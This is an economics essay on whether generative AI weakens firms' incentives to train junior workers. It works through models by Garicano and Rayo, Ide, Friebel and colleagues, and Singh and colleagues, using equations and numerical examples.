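Few people starting a profession can afford to buy their training, so most get it in exchange for work. A law firm gives new associates contracts to review, bills clients for the hours and pays the associates less than it collects. Generative AI can now do much of this work. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that firms are therefore losing their reason to train juniors, workers who are still learning an occupation. He called this the "AI-Becker problem" in an essay of the same name in the newsletter Silicon Continent.

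In Garicano's account, the firm has to earn its return on training while the training is still going on, because a trained junior can leave for a rival. A law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts, or $800,000 to $1.2 million for a year of 2,000 hours. The money covers the associate's salary and the time seniors spend teaching. If AI reviews the contracts instead, training becomes a pure cost to the firm.

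The essay credits Becker with the view that firms under-invest in general training because they fear poaching, a view Becker disputed. This error doesn't undermine the argument, because the juniors Garicano describes can't pay for their own training as Becker expected. They have no cash, and the labour they used to offer instead has lost its value.

He expects a sharp divide at what he calls the supervision threshold, an idea from his work with the economists Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. AI can do the tasks below it with little oversight, such as drafting a standard confidentiality agreement or writing a script to clean data. Tasks above it take judgment, such as seeing that an unusual business needs a custom contract or that AI-written code has a subtle security flaw. People above the threshold can direct AI and so handle far more work. People below it can't yet supervise AI and have to compete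 with it, and AI replaces the jobs in which they used to learn. Silicon Continent cites a technology executive who told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that his company had stopped hiring engineers below the middle grade, which usually requires three to seven years of experience. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### When a trainee produces less

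In the running example, a worker could produce $60,000 in the training year and the full cost of training was $20,000, so the firm broke even at a wage of $40,000. A wage floor of $35,000 would not have prevented this. Suppose AI takes over so much routine work that a trainee could now produce only $30,000. The break-even wage falls to $10,000, and with the same wage floor the firm loses at least $25,000 on the training year.

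Part of the training cost falls as well. The full cost of 20 included 8 of output the trainee gave up during lessons, and those hours are now worth only 4. That reduces the full cost to 16 and raises the wage that covers it to 14, still far below 35.

AI may also make trained workers more valuable, but this alone does not let the firm recover the cost of training. Suppose a trained worker's output rises from 80 to 110. In a competitive market rivals will pay her 110, so the firm that trained her recovers nothing, just as before. She would gain much from the training, but she can't live on 10 for a year and no bank will lend her the difference. Weaker competition does not guarantee the firm a larger return either. If it was keeping 10 a year of her output, and AI raises her output and her pay by the same amount, it still keeps 10.

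The example assumes that AI replaces the trainee's work, but AI can also improve it. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, cites a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34 per cent. He argues that whether AI replaces or improves a beginner's work depends on how firms use it. An autonomous system does the work itself, while an assistant that advises the beginner passes on what experienced colleagues know. If an assistant raised the trainee's output from 60 to 70, the firm could pay her up to 50 and still cover the training, so it could train her more easily than before.

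### How a senior sells knowledge for labour

Becker's condition treats all the training as happening in one period. A senior who can spread the teaching over several years has another way to earn a return, even if the junior's later pay equals the full value of her output. Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo model how this works in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017).

The senior in the model has general knowledge and could pass it all on at once, at no cost. The junior has no money, can't borrow and may leave at any time with whatever she has learned. Teaching her everything on the first day would create the most value, but she would then have no reason to stay and the senior would get nothing. So the senior teaches her gradually, and she works in exchange for the knowledge she still lacks.

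Let X(t) be what the junior can produce in a year with the knowledge she has at time t. Let T be the length of the training and r the interest rate. If she leaves at time t, she earns X(t) a year from then on, which is worth X(t)/r. If she stays, she earns nothing until T and then X(T) a year, which at time t is worth exp(−r(T − t))·X(T)/r. The senior needs the value of staying to be at least as high as the value of leaving. If it were higher, the senior could teach her a little more straight away and collect the extra output without losing her. The senior therefore makes the two values equal:

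X(t) = X(T)·exp(−r(T − t))

The junior's output grows at the rate of interest, just fast enough to keep her. The senior takes all of it until T. Discounted to the start, the output at any moment is worth exp(−rt)·X(t) = X(T)·exp(−rT), which doesn't depend on t because the growth in output exactly offsets the discounting. Over T years the senior therefore collects

T·X(T)·exp(−rT)

Longer training gives the senior more years of labour, but the junior has to start with less knowledge, which reduces her output in every year. The derivative of profit with respect to the length of training, T, is X(T)·exp(−rT)·(1 − rT), so profit is greatest when T = 1/r. At that length X(0) = X(T)/e, so the junior starts with enough knowledge to produce about 37 per cent of an expert's output. The senior gives her that much for nothing and the rest in exchange for labour. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule.

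With an interest rate of 10 per cent and an expert who produces $100,000 a year, the best length is ten years:

| Length of training | Junior's output at the start ($000 a year) | Present value of the senior's income ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61 | 303 |
| 10 years | 37 | 368 |
| 20 years | 14 | 271 |

If the senior taught everything on the first day, the junior's future output would be worth 1,000. If training takes ten years instead, the senior and the junior each get 368, and the delay destroys the other 264. An earlier draft of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) showed that a senior takes whatever savings a junior has and still teaches at the same pace, unless the savings exceed the value of the knowledge given free at the start, which is 368 here.

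The same draft also models a case where some of the knowledge is specific to the firm. If a fifth of a trained worker's output depends on something the firm owns, such as a trademark or a factory, the firm can keep collecting that fifth after the training ends. AI that takes over beginners' tasks threatens this income much less, because fully trained workers produce it.

The evidence that seniors deliberately hold back knowledge is mostly anecdotal. Garicano and Rayo mention consulting firms that move associates between clients and industries, and suggest that the firms do this to keep associates from becoming good enough at one kind of problem to set up alone. But a firm might instead rotate associates because clients value breadth. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Rayo imagined a master who takes ten years to teach what a novice could absorb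 in one or two. Many skills take longer than that to learn, so training in them may be long even if the senior holds nothing back.

*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) adds the junior's effort to the model. Juniors now also work too hard in exchange for training, and much of their early work is menial. The paper cites a study of American surgical residents who averaged 98 hours a week in hospital and spent about 20 of them on menial tasks. When all the excess effort goes into unskilled work, training still lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual interest rate. At 5 per cent that is 20 years, whereas the apprenticeships Adam Smith thought too long usually lasted seven. The model is better at explaining why juniors do menial work than at predicting how long they will do it.

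It also suggests that losing some of that work would not hurt juniors. In Fudenberg and Rayo's version, overwork shortens the training only if it is on skilled tasks, because the more a junior knows, the more her hard work on those tasks is worth to the senior. If AI made unskilled effort nearly worthless, the juniors firms still hired would spend their time on skilled work and finish sooner.

### The expertise leverage ratio

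Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added AI to the model. Its effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length does not change. If the ratio is below *e*, training gets shorter because the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could end it.

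A short extension of the 2017 model reproduces these results. Let A be the output of the novice who just outperforms AI, so that the ratio is R = X(T)/A. Nobody will pay for work below that level, since AI does it almost for nothing. The senior therefore has to start the junior at A or higher. Without AI the senior would start her at X(T)/e. If R is above e, then A is lower than X(T)/e, and the senior can carry on as before. If R is below e, the junior has to start at A, and her output still grows at the rate r. It reaches X(T) when

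A·exp(rT) = X(T), so T = ln(R)/r

The 2013 draft by Garicano and Rayo contains a close parallel. A junior who arrives able to produce more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of an expert's output gets no free knowledge, and her output grows at the interest rate from the start. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years if the expert produces more than e (about 2.7) times what the junior can produce on arrival, 6.9 years if the expert produces twice as much, and 1.8 years if the expert produces 1.2 times as much.

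This calculation credits the senior with everything the junior produces. That is correct if the firm can run AI on all its routine work and also give the junior harder work that AI can't do. It is wrong if she takes on a project that AI could have handled alone, because the firm then gives up A a year and gains only X(t) − A from using her. The senior's income becomes

T·X(T)·exp(−rT) − A·(1 − exp(−rT))/r

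and the best length is (1 − 1/R)/r. There is no threshold at e in this case. Every rise in A shortens the training and reduces the senior's income, even when the ratio is high. The table compares the two calculations for an expert who produces 100, at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

| Ratio R | AI floor A ($000 a year) | Length, counting all the junior's output | Senior's income ($000) | Length, subtracting what AI could do alone | Senior's income ($000) |
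|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 years | 368 | 8 years | 249 |
| 2.72 | 37 | 10 years | 368 | 6.3 years | 164 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.9 years | 347 | 5 years | 107 |
| 1.2 | 83 | 1.8 years | 152 | 1.7 years | 13 |

Garicano and Rayo's finding that the length is fixed above e matches the calculation without the subtraction, so their guarantee depends on juniors having work that AI would otherwise leave undone. If juniors and AI compete for the same projects, a ratio of 5 is not enough. With A at 20, the expert's output would have to rise from 100 to about 133 for the senior to earn as much as before AI.

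The definition of the ratio has changed between versions. An earlier draft of *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) divided the value of an AI-assisted graduate by what AI produces on its own. The later definition divides it by the output of the novice who just outperforms AI. The two ratios are about the same if that novice produces about as much as AI does. If AI alone produces 30, the novice working with AI produces 40, and an AI-assisted graduate produces 100, the earlier ratio is 3.3, which is above e, and the later one is 2.5, which is below it. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), in which Rayo explains the model, still advises companies to compare a trained worker who uses AI with AI alone.

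In slides he presented in September 2025, Garicano called apprenticeships safe "only if" the ratio exceeds e, whereas in the paper a ratio above e is enough to guarantee viability. A lower ratio need not do harm. Suppose that before AI an expert produced 100 and the senior earned 368 from training a junior. AI then raises the expert's output to 160 and the floor to 80. The ratio is only 2, but the senior's income is 80 × ln(2)/0.1 = 555, if the junior's output counts in full.

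Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor and the ceiling. A higher ceiling helps the firm in this model because the senior gets the return during training, when the junior works for less in exchange for the knowledge still to come. The more that knowledge is worth, the more labour she will give for it. A higher ceiling did not help the firm in the running example, because its return came after training, when rivals had bid the junior's pay up to her output.

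A wage floor weakens this effect, but it also makes training less profitable for the firm even without AI. Fudenberg and Rayo subtract a subsistence wage from all outputs. If the junior needs 35 a year to live on, the senior's income without AI falls from 368 to 239, and the junior has to start at about 59 instead of 37. The threshold of e then applies to outputs after the wage is subtracted, so AI begins to shorten the training only when its output reaches about 59, which is a ratio of 1.7 before subtracting the wage.

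A junior who reaches full output after 6.9 years instead of ten is better off, since the senior had been stretching the training out. The danger is that the firm stops hiring juniors, and whether it does depends on the cost of taking one on. Garicano lists high onboarding costs in his slides as a reason why training might collapse. If recruiting and settling in a junior costs the firm 200, the senior's income covers that at a ratio of 2, where it is 347, but no longer covers it at a ratio of about 1.3, when AI can produce 77 to the expert's 100. If the junior displaces AI from projects that AI could do alone, the firm stops hiring much sooner, while the ratio is still above e.

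Garicano and Rayo's model also gives reason to doubt that AI assistants encourage training. In the running example, an assistant that makes beginners more productive helps to pay for their training. In the model, it also narrows the gap between a beginner and an expert. A support agent who can already handle most calls with an assistant's help has less reason to accept low pay from someone who could teach her the rest.

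### Which seniors the juniors learn from

Garicano and Rayo study one senior and one junior. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy and finds that AI can slow growth even if every junior still has a job. The knowledge juniors acquire is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it by working beside someone who has it.

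People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are identical and have no wealth, while experts differ in skill. Production needs an expert and a set of routine tasks. Novices can do all of these tasks, while machines do some of them better but cannot do the rest, so an expert who produces anything hires several novices. Each novice works for one expert and enters the next period with that expert's level of skill.

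Novices will accept lower wages to work for a better mentor, because they will earn more later. They would even pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money, so wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places even when they pay nothing. The next tier of experts pays positive wages that balance the number of applicants and places. The least skilled experts hire nobody, because they would lose money at the going wage. Ide compares the best experts to top professional firms, which turn away many applicants and whose recruits work very long hours for their pay.

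Suppose machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, so each top expert needs fewer novices. The novices they would have hired go to weaker experts instead, some of whom could not hire any before. Output rises at once, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts are producing. But more of the next generation learns from weaker experts, so it passes on less skill to the generation after it.

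A small example shows how large such an effect could be. Ten novices enter an occupation, and each eventually reaches the skill of the expert they work for. If six work for experts with a skill of 100 and four for experts with a skill of 60, the next generation's average skill is 84. If automation cuts the number of places with the top experts to four and the other six novices go to the weaker ones, the average falls to 76, even though all ten novices still have jobs.

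The loss comes from the limit on wages. Automation makes expertise more valuable, so a novice who could borrow would pay to keep a place with a top expert. Since she can't borrow, the expert ignores what the place is worth to her and to everyone she will later teach. In Ide's model, automation can therefore make the discounted income of present and future generations lower than if nobody had adopted it.

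But automation can also have an opposing scale effect. If machines save top experts time on supervision, each expert can take on more projects. In the example, each project at the top might need four novices instead of six, but if the experts run twice as many projects, they take eight novices in all. The next generation's average skill then rises to 92. Growth speeds up or slows down depending on whether the total number of novices with the best experts, across all projects, rises or falls. Technologies that create new work for juniors also speed up growth, because they lead the best experts to hire more juniors.

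Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than the scale effect, perhaps because the technology has saved experts little time so far or because an expert can attend to only so many people. This judgment rests on the weaker employment of juniors in occupations exposed to AI, but those figures do not show where the juniors went. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, as the model predicts. Studies of recessions and of large firms' hiring show that a person's first employer can affect earnings and skills for years. To test the theory, researchers would need to track which employers and mentors juniors end up with, because the number of entry-level jobs could hold steady while the quality of training fell.

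The baseline model assumes that every routine task brings a novice equally close to the expert's knowledge, which overstates how much a good deal of routine work teaches. A junior banker who corrects spreadsheets, for example, may learn little from the managing director. Ide relaxes the assumption in an extension. Tasks that teach nothing can still matter because they are part of what a novice gives the expert in return for a training place.

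### If AI keeps approaching expert level

The calculations with the expertise leverage ratio hold AI's ability fixed, but a junior who starts ten years of training has to guess how good AI will be at the end of it. Suppose an expert produces 100 and AI starts at 20. The ratio is 5, well above e, so the senior starts the junior at an output of 37, which grows by 10 per cent a year. If AI's output rises at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, it overtakes hers after about four years and reaches the expert's level after about six and a half. A junior who foresees this won't accept low pay in return for knowledge that will be worth little by the time she has it. A high ratio today is therefore reassuring only if experts' output keeps rising too, or if AI improves slowly relative to the length of the training.

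In September 2025 Garicano still classed generative AI as mostly low-level: good at routine cognitive work but often lacking expert judgment. In April 2026 Kellogg Insight reported that large language models were doing many common apprentice tasks increasingly well, often much more efficiently than the average trainee. Models have improved a good deal since then, and AI with expert-level knowledge is no longer a remote possibility.

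The outcome depends on whether AI can work alone and on how much computing power there is. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) describes three cases, using a model by Ide and the economist Eduard Talamàs. If AI can only advise, everyone who works with it produces about the same, and the pay gap between novices and experts closes. If AI can work alone but there isn't enough computing power to solve every problem, human time keeps its value and people end up working alongside AI. If there is more computing power than problems to use it on, so that it costs nothing, AI does most of the work and may leave people with nothing to contribute. In that last case, a junior on a project displaces an AI that could have done the work for free, so the firm should subtract the AI's output from hers when deciding whether to train her.

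As the ratio approaches 1, the length of training and the senior's income both fall to zero. Society also loses less from missing experts, at least on work that AI can do in their place. If an expert produces 100 a year and AI alone produces 95, society loses 5 a year for each missing expert, compared with 50 when AI produces half as much as an expert. The worst outcome is that AI becomes good enough for firms to stop training juniors, then stays well below expert level for decades. The present experts would retire, and few people would have learned enough to replace them. Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight that society could start to lose knowledge instead of accumulating it. The economy would also be short of people who can tell when AI is wrong, and comparing the output of experts and AI leaves out their value.

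Garicano and Rayo both want universities to prepare students to add something to what AI can do from their first day at work. Garicano also says that any solution must cope with a rising supervision threshold. Better-prepared graduates would help firms where early teaching is expensive. In the basic model, however, teaching costs the senior nothing, and a junior who arrives knowing more than the AI floor requires is less profitable to train. Fudenberg and Rayo find that such a junior gets a shorter and easier apprenticeship because the senior has less knowledge left to sell her.

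## The view that firms will still need to train juniors

Seniors retire or change careers, and a firm that has trained no juniors must replace them from outside. Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, reported that IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, used this argument to defend the company's plan to triple its entry-level hiring. She expected firms that cut junior jobs to run short of mid-level managers, pay more to poach replacements, and wait longer for them to learn the company's systems. IBM has also rewritten its junior jobs, so new software engineers spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

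A company's statement that it plans to hire more graduates is weak evidence that it will. In October 2025 IBM's chief executive said the company would probably hire more graduates over the next year than it had in the past few years. A week later IBM announced thousands of job cuts, though it expected new hiring to keep its American headcount roughly flat.

On LaMoreaux's argument, firms would still have a reason to train juniors even if juniors could no longer do routine work in exchange for their training, which is the problem Garicano and Rayo described. Firms may also want people who can take over when AI fails, and workers may prefer employers who teach them something.

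### How many juniors it takes to replace the seniors who leave

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that have a fixed number of tasks to complete in each period. A senior completes more tasks than a junior. Each working junior has a probability q of learning enough to become a senior in the next period. At the end of every period, a fraction dⱼ of the juniors and dₛ of the seniors leave for good. Firms choose how many of each to employ, but together they can't employ more seniors than there are. If J and S are the numbers of juniors and seniors now, the number of seniors in the next period is

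S′ = (1 − dₛ)S + q(1 − dⱼ)J

In the long run, the juniors who qualify and stay must replace the seniors who leave, so

J/S = dₛ / [q(1 − dⱼ)]

The ratio of juniors to seniors that a firm needs does not depend on output per worker. Suppose that 20 of every 100 seniors leave in a period, and that one junior in ten stays and qualifies. To replace the seniors who leave, the firm needs 200 juniors for every 100 seniors. If AI doubles what everyone can do, the firm needs half as many people for the same tasks, but still two juniors for each senior. If AI helps juniors learn faster, so that one in four stays and qualifies, the firm needs only 80 juniors for every 100 seniors. Friebel and colleagues call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid and one with fewer a diamond. In their model, only faster learning permanently turns a pyramid into a diamond.

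The number of junior jobs can fall even if the ratio stays stable. When the number of tasks is fixed, junior employment falls whether AI raises seniors' output, raises juniors' output or speeds up learning. In an extension of the model, lower costs draw in new firms, and total junior employment can rise if customers buy much more when prices fall.

### A hiring freeze and a lost cohort

The ratio can also swing widely before it returns to its old level. The table works through one of the simulations by Friebel and colleagues, for a typical firm with 100 tasks. Half the juniors and 41 per cent of the seniors leave each period, and a junior learns with probability 0.79. AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 tasks to 2.42, and a junior's from 1 to 1.02. The last column assumes that the firm keeps its existing juniors before hiring new ones.

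| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior | New juniors hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41.0 | 42.6 | 1.04 | 38.1 |
| 1 (AI arrives) | 41.0 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 39.9 | 1.63 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 26.3 | 0.87 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 1.10 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 1.02 | 26.2 |
| Long run | 28.7 | 29.8 | 1.04 | 26.7 |

When AI arrives, the 41 seniors can complete 99.3 of the 100 tasks, so the firm hires no juniors and lets go of most of those it still has. By the next period, 41 per cent of those seniors have left and almost nobody has qualified to replace them. The 24.5 who remain complete 59 tasks, and the firm needs about 40 juniors for the other 41 tasks. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort". People who enter one period later have slightly more openings than there were before AI.

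The swings occur because one extra senior now means 0.35 fewer seniors in the next period. She has a 59% chance of still being there, but she does the work of 2.37 juniors, of whom 0.94 on average would have stayed and become seniors. A surplus of seniors therefore turns into a smaller shortage, then into a still smaller surplus. If AI raised output more evenly, to 1.45 tasks for a senior and 1.35 for a junior, an extra senior would displace only about one junior. The number of juniors would then fall from 42.6 to 30 and recover smoothly to 36.4. But if juniors learn very fast and seniors produce far more than juniors, the swings grow until the firm alternates forever between hiring many juniors and hiring none.

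Each simulated period may represent a long time. If 41 per cent of seniors leave in each period, a senior stays for 2.4 periods on average. If that represents 20 years of work, each period lasts about eight years, and so does the hiring freeze.

Faster learning affects hiring only after a delay, because the firm has no extra seniors until the juniors qualify. In another simulation, when the probability of learning rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the firm eventually goes from 81 juniors and 11 seniors to 58 juniors and 23 seniors, and the ratio of juniors to seniors falls from 7.5 to 2.5.

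Friebel and colleagues compared their predictions with American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. After 2022, a larger share of technology and finance firms advertised no junior jobs, and the ratio of junior to senior advertisements fell in both sectors. A lasting fall would point to faster learning, but three years of data is too little to tell a lasting fall from a long hiring freeze. Advertisements also reflect the people a firm wants to hire, whereas the model's ratio describes the people it employs.

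### When a firm's own seniors are worth more than outsiders

In the basic model, a firm can always hire seniors at the market wage, so hiring juniors today has no effect on its later profits. Friebel and colleagues therefore add firm-specific skills. A senior hired from outside completes fewer tasks in her first period than one the firm promoted, so the firm can pay a promoted senior less than her work is worth.

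In one version of the first simulation, an outsider completes 0.4 fewer tasks, and people value next period's income at 95 per cent of today's. A promoted senior then completes 2.37 times as many tasks as a junior but earns only 1.92 times as much. This wage compression makes promoted seniors profitable, so firms promote entirely from within.

The firm's value rises as soon as AI arrives, because the firm needs fewer people for the same work. After that, its value rises and falls with the number of seniors it has. In period 2 of the table, the firm has 15 per cent fewer seniors than in the long run, so it earns less from their specific skills. It can't hire seniors from outside to make up the difference, because every other firm is short of them too and keeps those it has.

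LaMoreaux wants companies to hire juniors before the shortage arrives, but the firms in this model don't, even when skills are firm-specific. Once a firm has enough people for its current tasks, another junior's wage is higher than her future value to the firm as a senior. Firms hire juniors because they have work for them now, and new seniors are a by-product. The model therefore explains why junior hiring might recover after a freeze, but gives little support to the idea that foresight will prevent one.

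### What the recovery depends on

Hiring recovers only if juniors' current work stays valuable. Friebel and colleagues assume that a junior's output is worth more than she could earn elsewhere. In their model, AI makes people faster but completes no tasks alone, whereas Garicano worried that AI would take over the tasks. If AI could do the 41 tasks that the seniors leave undone in period 2, the firm would not need 40 juniors. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether AI will do juniors' tasks on its own, and neither model can settle that.

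AI also improves only once in the simulation. If it raised seniors' output by a further 69 per cent by period 2, the remaining 24.5 seniors could complete all 100 tasks, and the freeze would continue. AI is improving quickly relative to the time it takes to train a senior, so another freeze could begin before the first one ends.

In the model, juniors learn by working, and nobody has to spend time teaching them. In practice juniors need help from seniors, and the simulated firm has the most juniors per senior when seniors are scarcest. If juniors learned more slowly then because nobody had time to help them, the shortage of seniors would last longer.

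In the model, firms can also hire and dismiss people at no cost. If firms had to pay recruitment costs or severance, one that foresaw the surge would have reason to keep some juniors through the freeze, so the model may exaggerate the swings. Friebel and colleagues say that firing costs would leave the long-run outcome unchanged in some cases but make the path to it much harder to work out.

Another assumption is that enough people always want junior jobs. In the first simulation, juniors accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they may become seniors. If they value income next period at 95 per cent of the same income today, their pay falls from 84 per cent of outside pay before AI to 61 per cent afterwards. By accepting lower pay, they pay for part of their training, much as Becker expected, and they pay more after AI.

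In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) allow people to choose other careers. Suppose a career pays 40 in its junior half and 60 in its senior half. If machines can do junior work for 10 per cent less, their model implies that junior pay falls to 36 and senior pay rises to about 64.4. Total pay rises slightly, but more of it comes late. If money half a career away is worth half as much today, the career's present value falls from 70 to 68.2. Fewer people then enter it, so the supply of seniors shrinks.

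This happens even though people in the model can borrow freely and markets work perfectly. High pay for seniors therefore doesn't guarantee that enough people will train to become seniors. Long-run output falls when automation saves too little to make up for the loss of experienced workers, but larger savings can raise it. Asriyan and colleagues found that among American industries that adopted robots, employment fell more and the workforce grew older where robots mainly took over junior tasks. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be for AI, because robots and generative AI affect different jobs.

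### People who can take over when AI fails

Managers say they want people to check AI's work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity and randomly varied the kind of work each manager read about. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of context than when they were standardised, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers rated the importance of human review of AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 even for the standardised tasks, and slightly higher for the others.

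The same managers don't expect to hire more people to do the reviewing. Over the next two years, 31.3 per cent expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors and 5.5 per cent expected an increase. For experienced workers the figures were 24.9 and 10.1 per cent. Most expected no effect on hiring in either group, but 43 per cent of large firms in the information economy expected to hire fewer juniors. These answers concern hypothetical choices and future plans, and the firms may act differently.

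Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask how much of the work a firm should keep giving to people once AI does it better. They distinguish AI's capability, which is how much it produces when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. Involving a less skilled worker lowers output while AI is working. But when AI fails she has to do the job alone, and involvement affects how well she can do it. In each period her skill changes by

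(1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here s is her skill and α is AI's capability, both measured as output. π is the probability that AI fails, h is her involvement, from 0 to 1, φ is the speed at which she learns, and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. Her skill holds steady when h = γ/(φπ + γ). The involvement she needs rises as AI becomes more reliable, because she gets less practice at working alone, even though the firm then needs her skill less often.

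One of the paper's examples shows which workers a firm would involve if no other firm competed for them. AI produces 0.5 when it works, but it fails 45 per cent of the time now and 35 per cent in the next and final period. The firm does best if each worker reaches a skill of about 0.25 by that final period.

| Worker's skill now | Involvement the firm chooses | Skill in the next period | Skill if the firm did not involve her |
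|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The firm involves its least skilled workers most. They are furthest behind AI, so they learn more from the same amount of involvement. Improving a skilled worker further also costs more, because the market wage rises faster at higher levels of skill. The firm's target for workers' skill is only half of what AI produces, because the firm pays for skill all the time but needs it only when AI fails.

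This reason to train can disappear if the firm expects AI to be slightly more reliable. If it expected AI to fail 30 per cent of the time in the next period instead of 35, its target would drop to about 0.08 and it would involve none of the three workers. A more capable AI in the next period would make no difference, because human skill matters in that period only when AI is not working.

The model may understate the value of skilled people, because everyone in it can see when AI has failed. Many of AI's mistakes look like good work. Someone with half of AI's ability might cope when AI breaks down but miss an error in a contract or a program, so firms that worry about hidden errors would need much more skilled reviewers.

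### Competing for workers who want to learn

A firm that competes for workers may also offer training to attract them. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm to their model, which pays the same wage for the same skill. Workers choose between the two firms based partly on how much skill each job will build and partly on personal taste.

This can be profitable. Suppose that two firms each make a profit of 100 on every worker and each attract half of the workers. One firm gives its workers more to do, which costs it 5 per worker but raises its share to 55 per cent. Its profit per worker in the market rises from 50 to 0.55 × 95 = 52.25. If the other firm copies it, they split the workers equally again and each makes 47.5. Both firms now invest in skill and earn less than before, while the workers keep the benefit. But if the first firm's share had risen only to 52 per cent, its profit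 would have fallen to 49.4, so it would not have made the change.

Competition for mobile workers can therefore shift firms' involvement from the least skilled to the most skilled of the workers still below AI's level. A firm loses little by involving workers close to AI's level, because they are almost as good as AI. These workers also gain more from extra skill, since pay rises faster at higher skill levels. But the best workers also earn the highest wages and leave the firm a smaller profit, so in some cases the firm most involves people a little further below AI's level. Singh and colleagues prove these results for an upper range of skill, and the pattern may differ among the weakest workers.

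Whether mobility raises or lowers investment depends on how strongly workers respond to the chance to learn. In the last period, a firm without competitors involves nobody less skilled than AI, because it has no later use for their skill. Competing firms do involve such workers if enough of them would choose a job for what it teaches. If workers respond only weakly, involving them in the earlier period does little to help a firm recruit, and they can still take their skills elsewhere. Singh and colleagues prove that mobility then lowers investment or leaves it unchanged, at least for workers whom neither kind of firm would involve later. Becker's logic suggests the same direction for general skills that the employer has to pay for. In the paper's examples, investment can rise or move to a later period when workers respond strongly.

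Competition also changes the effect of better AI. A more capable system gives a worker more to learn from, so firms gain more by involving her. Greater reliability can increase or reduce how much firms involve her, and in one example involvement is highest when AI fails about half the time. That result depends on the assumption that people learn best from a mix of working with and without AI.

Standardised pay matters a great deal in the model, because firms compete through learning when they can't offer different wages for the same skill. In an extension, firms can also pay a bonus above the market wage, and a numerical study gives much the same results. However, a bonus doesn't capture Becker's case, in which trainees accept lower pay. The model also assumes that every worker earns the firm a profit, whereas a firm in Becker's market would gain nothing by attracting more workers.

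A two-period model also leaves out most of a career. With more periods, the firm could use a worker's skill for longer, but AI would have longer to improve and the worker would have more chances to leave. Singh and colleagues also study only how much of the work a firm gives to someone it already employs, so their results don't show that it would hire a beginner.

### Waiting for other firms to train

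If seniors can change employers, each firm may prefer to let others train them. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers choose again between the two firms at the start of the second period, and each firm expects to get half of them, regardless of where they trained. A firm that pays to build skill therefore expects to keep half of the later benefit, and would expect to keep only a twentieth if there were 20 such firms.

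In one example, this leads one of two identical firms to involve its workers fully, while the other doesn't involve its workers at all and later hires some of those its competitor trained. The firm that trains earns 7.465 per worker, and the one that doesn't earns 7.732, almost 4 per cent more. The example relies on an AI that fails 72 per cent of the time at first, so it shows that free-riding is possible but not how common it would be. The firm that trains still has a reason to continue, because if it stopped, neither firm would have skilled workers later.

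A coming shortage of seniors does not remove this problem, because the shortage will raise seniors' pay, and if their skills are general, that gain goes to them and not to the firm that trained them. LaMoreaux's point that outsiders need time to adapt is therefore a better reason to train than the shortage alone. It applies most to firms with complicated systems of their own, and least to firms whose seniors could be fully productive at a competitor within weeks.

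*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-rider problem to a whole economy. In the paper, people start as workers, learn by doing tasks and become managers once they have enough skill. Managers create new tasks using the same technology that automates old ones. The more tasks firms leave to workers, the faster everyone learns. But each firm is too small to affect how much skill the industry has, so it ignores this benefit when it decides what to automate. A worker can't solve the problem by offering to work for less, because many people do the same tasks and one person's pay cut is too small to change whether a firm automates them.

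If people can learn a great deal at work, the same technology can lead to two different long-run outcomes. In the better one, workers learn quickly and are reluctant to stop learning and become managers, so firms have to pay managers much more than workers. Workers' relatively low pay makes automation less attractive, which leaves them more tasks to learn from. In the worse outcome, workers learn slowly, their pay is higher relative to managers' pay, and firms automate more, which leaves workers few tasks to learn from and keeps their learning slow.

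Cheaper technology speeds up learning in the better outcome, because managers use it to create more work, but slows it in the worse one. If the technology is cheap enough, firms may automate every existing task. New entrants then become managers at once, with only the skill they started with. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a "human-capital trap". Workers bear nearly all of the loss, and firms' profits are about the same in both outcomes, so employers would gain little by moving to the better one even if they could coordinate.

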